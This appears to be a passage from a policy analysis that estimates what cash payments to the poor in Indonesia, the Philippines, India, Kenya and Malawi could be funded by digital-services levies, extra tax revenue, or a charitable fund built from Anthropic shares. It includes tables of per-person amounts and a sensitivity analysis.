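| National poverty line, per person per year | $425 | $560 | $230 | $400 | $220 |
| Existing benefit, per member of a recipient family per year | $40 | $80 | $13 | $45 | $22 |

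The poverty lines are only roughly comparable. India last set an official line for 2011–12, so the table adjusts it for inflation since then. Kenya's is the rural line, and the urban one is much higher. Malawi's comes from a 2019–20 survey. Malawi's dollar figures are the least reliable, because its official exchange rate has long differed from the market rate.

Social assistance means PKH and food aid in Indonesia, 4Ps in the Philippines, and everything the Indian government sends through direct benefit transfer, including farm payments and subsidies. The existing benefits are PKH, 4Ps, India's PM-KISAN, Kenya's stipend of 2,000 shillings a month for old people and other vulnerable groups, and a cash transfer in Malawi that foreign donors mostly pay for. The table shows each of these benefits divided by the size of a typical recipient family.

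Malawi's government collects about $77 per person in tax each year. If it spent all of that on equal cash payments and nothing on schools, clinics or other services, each person would get about $61 after costs, a little over a quarter of the poverty line. Indonesia collects a smaller share of its GDP in tax than Malawi does, but this comes to about $455 per person.

### What each source of money would pay

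Kenya's taxes on foreign digital companies take a small percentage of their local sales. They raised $12 million last year, about 0.009 percent of Kenya's GDP, and are the only taxes of this kind with a recent revenue figure. For the other four countries, the table uses a hypothetical levy that raises the same share of GDP.

| Source of money, and who gets it | Indonesia | Philippines | India | Kenya | Malawi |
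|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy on foreign digital companies, paid to everyone | $0.36 | $0.31 | $0.19 | $0.17 | $0.04 |
| The same levy, paid to a fifth of people | $1.80 | $1.50 | $0.95 | $0.85 | $0.20 |
| One extra percent of GDP in tax, paid to everyone | $40 | $35 | $21 | $19 | $4.70 |
| The same tax, paid to a fifth of people | $200 | $175 | $105 | $95 | $24 |
| Closing the tax gap, paid to everyone | $200 | $175 | $105 | $95 | $24 |
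| Closing the tax gap, paid to a fifth of people | $1,000 | $870 | $530 | $475 | $120 |
| Outside fund, paid to each extremely poor person | $4.10 | $4.10 | $4.10 | $4.10 | $4.10 |

The levy pays almost nothing per person in any country. Kenya's raises about 21 cents per person, of which people would receive 17 cents. Indonesia's VAT on digital services would pay more, about $1.50 per person after costs, but Indonesians themselves bear most of that tax.

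The levy should grow as Kenyans buy more online. Human Rights Watch cites a forecast that the country's digital economy, including Kenyan companies, will contribute $5 billion to GDP by 2028. If foreign companies alone declared $5 billion in sales, a 3 percent levy would raise $150 million, enough to pay each Kenyan about $2.10 a year. For the levy to raise as much as an extra 1 percent of GDP in domestic tax, foreign companies' sales to Kenyans would have to equal a third of GDP.

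One extra percent of GDP would make a noticeable difference in the three Asian countries. In Indonesia it would give every resident $40, as much as each member of a PKH family gets now. PKH costs about a tenth as much because it reaches about one person in seven. The payment would be less than half the existing benefit in Kenya and about a fifth of the existing benefit in Malawi.

But residents would have to pay this tax before getting any of it back. The average Indonesian would pay about $50 and receive $40, so only people who paid less than $40 in extra tax would gain.

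Raising even 1 percent of GDP can be politically dangerous. In 2024, a Kenyan tax bill that would have raised taxes on cooking oil and sanitary pads set off nationwide protests. A government that raises the money will also have other uses for it. In Mathare, a Nairobi settlement of 100,000 people, residents have fought for years to get a single public elementary school, according to Human Rights Watch.

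Closing the whole tax gap estimated by the IMF would pay five times as much. Baer and colleagues put the average gap at about 5 percent of GDP for both emerging and low-income economies, so the table uses 5 percent throughout. Indonesia's gap may be wider, since it collects 9 percent of GDP while most emerging economies collect around 17.5 percent.

Few governments could close such a gap in one reform. Among countries that raised their tax ratios between 1990 and 2022, the median gain was more than 6 percent of GDP for those that had four separate spells of at least three years of rising revenue, and less than 2 percent for those whose revenue rose only now and then. Indonesia would have to raise its tax revenue by more than half, and it could pay the table's $200 only if it spent none of the increase on roads, teachers or debt.

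### A stake in Anthropic

The outside fund is modelled on Anthropic's public benefit fund, but it gives all its money to the extremely poor, which Anthropic has not committed to doing.

*Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside about 847 million shares in October. On 3 December the shares traded at $122.14, which valued the company at nearly $2.2 trillion (ABC Bourse, *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%*, 2026). At that price the stake is worth $103 billion. This is slightly less than 5 percent of the company, probably because Anthropic issued new shares when it went public in November.

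If the fund pays out 4 percent a year, it has $4.1 billion to give away. The World Bank (2026) counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3.00 a day, adjusted for local prices. Its latest report puts their number at 811 million, according to Crónica Viva's *Banco Mundial* (2026). The formula then gives

b = 0.8 × $4.14 billion / 811 million ≈ $4.10 a year.

The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* estimates that an extremely poor person consumes about $1.95 a day on average. That figure is also adjusted for price differences between countries. If goods cost 40 percent as much in her village as in the United States, $4.10 in the village buys what about $10 buys in the United States, or about five days' consumption.

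The payment also depends heavily on when the shares are valued. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in the public offering, and they closed their first day at $97.17, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The payment would be $2.80 at the offering price and $3.25 at the closing price. A fund could smooth its payments by basing each one on its average value over several years, as many university endowments do.

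If the shares pay no dividend, the fund has to sell about 34 million of them in the first year to raise the 4 percent. After ten years of this it would hold a third fewer shares. The payments would keep their value only if the share price rose by 4 percent a year on top of inflation.

The shares that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged were worth $112 billion at the offering price (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). At $122.14 a share, they are worth about $165 billion. Adding all of them to the fund would raise the payment to only about $10.60.

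Pollard also quotes an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the value of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to what donors intend to give. If all of it went to the extremely poor as cash, each person would get about $36 a year. Donors will spend some of it on other causes, such as medical research or animal welfare.

The fund is small for the world but large for a single poor country. If it paid only the roughly three-quarters of Malawians who are extremely poor, each would get about $200 a year, nearly the national poverty line. The payments would equal about a quarter of Malawi's GDP, so they could strengthen the currency and raise some prices far more than the cash trials in Kenya did. If the same money were shared among the 3.7 billion people who live on less than $8.30 a day, each would get 90 cents a year.

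Even if the fund divides its money equally among the extremely poor, it matters much more to Malawi than to Indonesia. Malawi would receive about $3 per resident, more than 70 times what the assumed levy would pay. Only about one Indonesian in twenty is extremely poor, so Indonesia would receive about 20 cents per resident, less than the levy would pay there.

A leakage rate of 15 percent may also be too low for this fund. Crónica Viva reports that the World Bank expects that by 2030, 87 percent of the extremely poor will live in sub-Saharan Africa, in fragile or conflict-ridden places, or both. Those places include South Kivu, where the GiveDirectly fraud took place.

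### Paying only the poorest fifth

Paying 1 percent of GDP to the poorest fifth of the population gives each recipient as much as paying 5 percent of GDP to everyone, and 1 percent is much easier to raise. But the government can't reliably tell who those people are.

Suppose Kenya spends an extra 1 percent of GDP on payments to 11.4 million people, a fifth of its population, and chooses them with a proxy-means test as accurate as the one in Bangladesh, which identified 52 percent of the poorest households. About 5.9 million recipients would belong to the poorest fifth. The other 5.5 million would not, and as a result 5.5 million people in the poorest fifth would get nothing.

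Each recipient gets $95. Averaged over everyone in the poorest fifth, including those the test missed, that is about $50 per person, compared with $19 if the government paid all Kenyans equally. In the other four countries, targeting also gives the poorest fifth 2.6 times as much as equal payments would, if the tests there are as accurate as Kenya's.

Because recipients already have some income, a payment well below the poverty line can still lift some of them above it. Kenya's $95 payment is about a quarter of its rural poverty line of $400, but it would lift someone who lives on $310 a year just above that line. In Indonesia, where the $200 payment is nearly half the line, it could do the same for someone on $230. Malawi's $24 would be enough only for people who were already very close to the line.

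If Kenya closed its tax gap and paid the money to a fifth of its people, each recipient would get $475 a year, more than the rural poverty line. In Malawi, each would get $120, a little over half the line. Errors in choosing recipients would then be much more serious, because a poor Kenyan family of five that the test wrongly rejected would miss out on almost $2,400 a year, while a better-off family might receive it.

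In Kenya, a levy of 1 percent of GDP easily covers a proxy-means test to identify the poor, at about $1 per person. In Malawi, 5 percent of the levy's revenue would be about 30 cents per person, just enough to visit every household once every three years, with nothing left for other administration.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The table changes one assumption at a time and shows the payment per Kenyan from the levy and from one extra percent of GDP. The last column shows what the outside fund would pay each extremely poor person.

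| Change | Kenya's levy | One extra percent of GDP | Outside fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.17 | $19 | $4.10 |
| Leakage falls from 15 to 7.5 percent | $0.18 | $21 | $4.50 |
| Kenya wins the right to tax all profit on local sales | $0.42 | $19 | $4.10 |
| AI profits are ten times larger | Up to $1.70 | $19 | Up to $41 |
| The government pays only a fifth of people | $0.85 | $95 | Not applicable |

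Halving leakage has the smallest effect on payments. It raises each one by about 9 percent, because 87.5 cents of each dollar would arrive instead of 80. That is still worth doing when the budget is large. If India raised an extra one percent of GDP, halving leakage would deliver nearly $3 billion more each year, while for Kenya's levy it would deliver less than $1 million more.

Winning the right to tax profits has a larger effect on the levy, but only under generous assumptions. The 42 cents depends on Kenya replacing its levy with a tax on all the profit from local sales and raising $30 million a year. Latif's proposed 5 percent tax on payments would yield 28 cents. The stalled OECD plan would yield only about 6 cents, so Kenya could lose money by accepting it in place of the levy.

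A tenfold rise in AI profits matters most, but its effect differs by source. Kenya's levy would still raise $12 million if companies' profits rose but their sales didn't, so the $1.70 figure depends on sales to Kenyans also rising tenfold.

The fund would gain from higher profits wherever in the world they arose. But investors have already paid for some of the growth they expect, so profits could rise tenfold while the share price rose much less. The $41 figure is based on a tenfold rise in the share price as well, which would make Anthropic worth about $22 trillion.

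The payment could rise further if the board used its power to enlarge the fund's stake as Anthropic grows. If each 50 percent step is measured from the previous one, a tenfold rise in the company's value from the baseline would pass five steps, and the stake could grow from 5 to 15 percent. Each extremely poor person might then get around $120 a year, if the fund chose to spend the money this way.

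Larger sales and stronger taxing rights multiply each other's effect on Kenya's own revenue. If sales rose tenfold and Kenya could tax all the profit on them, each Kenyan would get about $4.20 a year. Collecting an extra 1% of GDP in domestic tax would raise more than four times as much.
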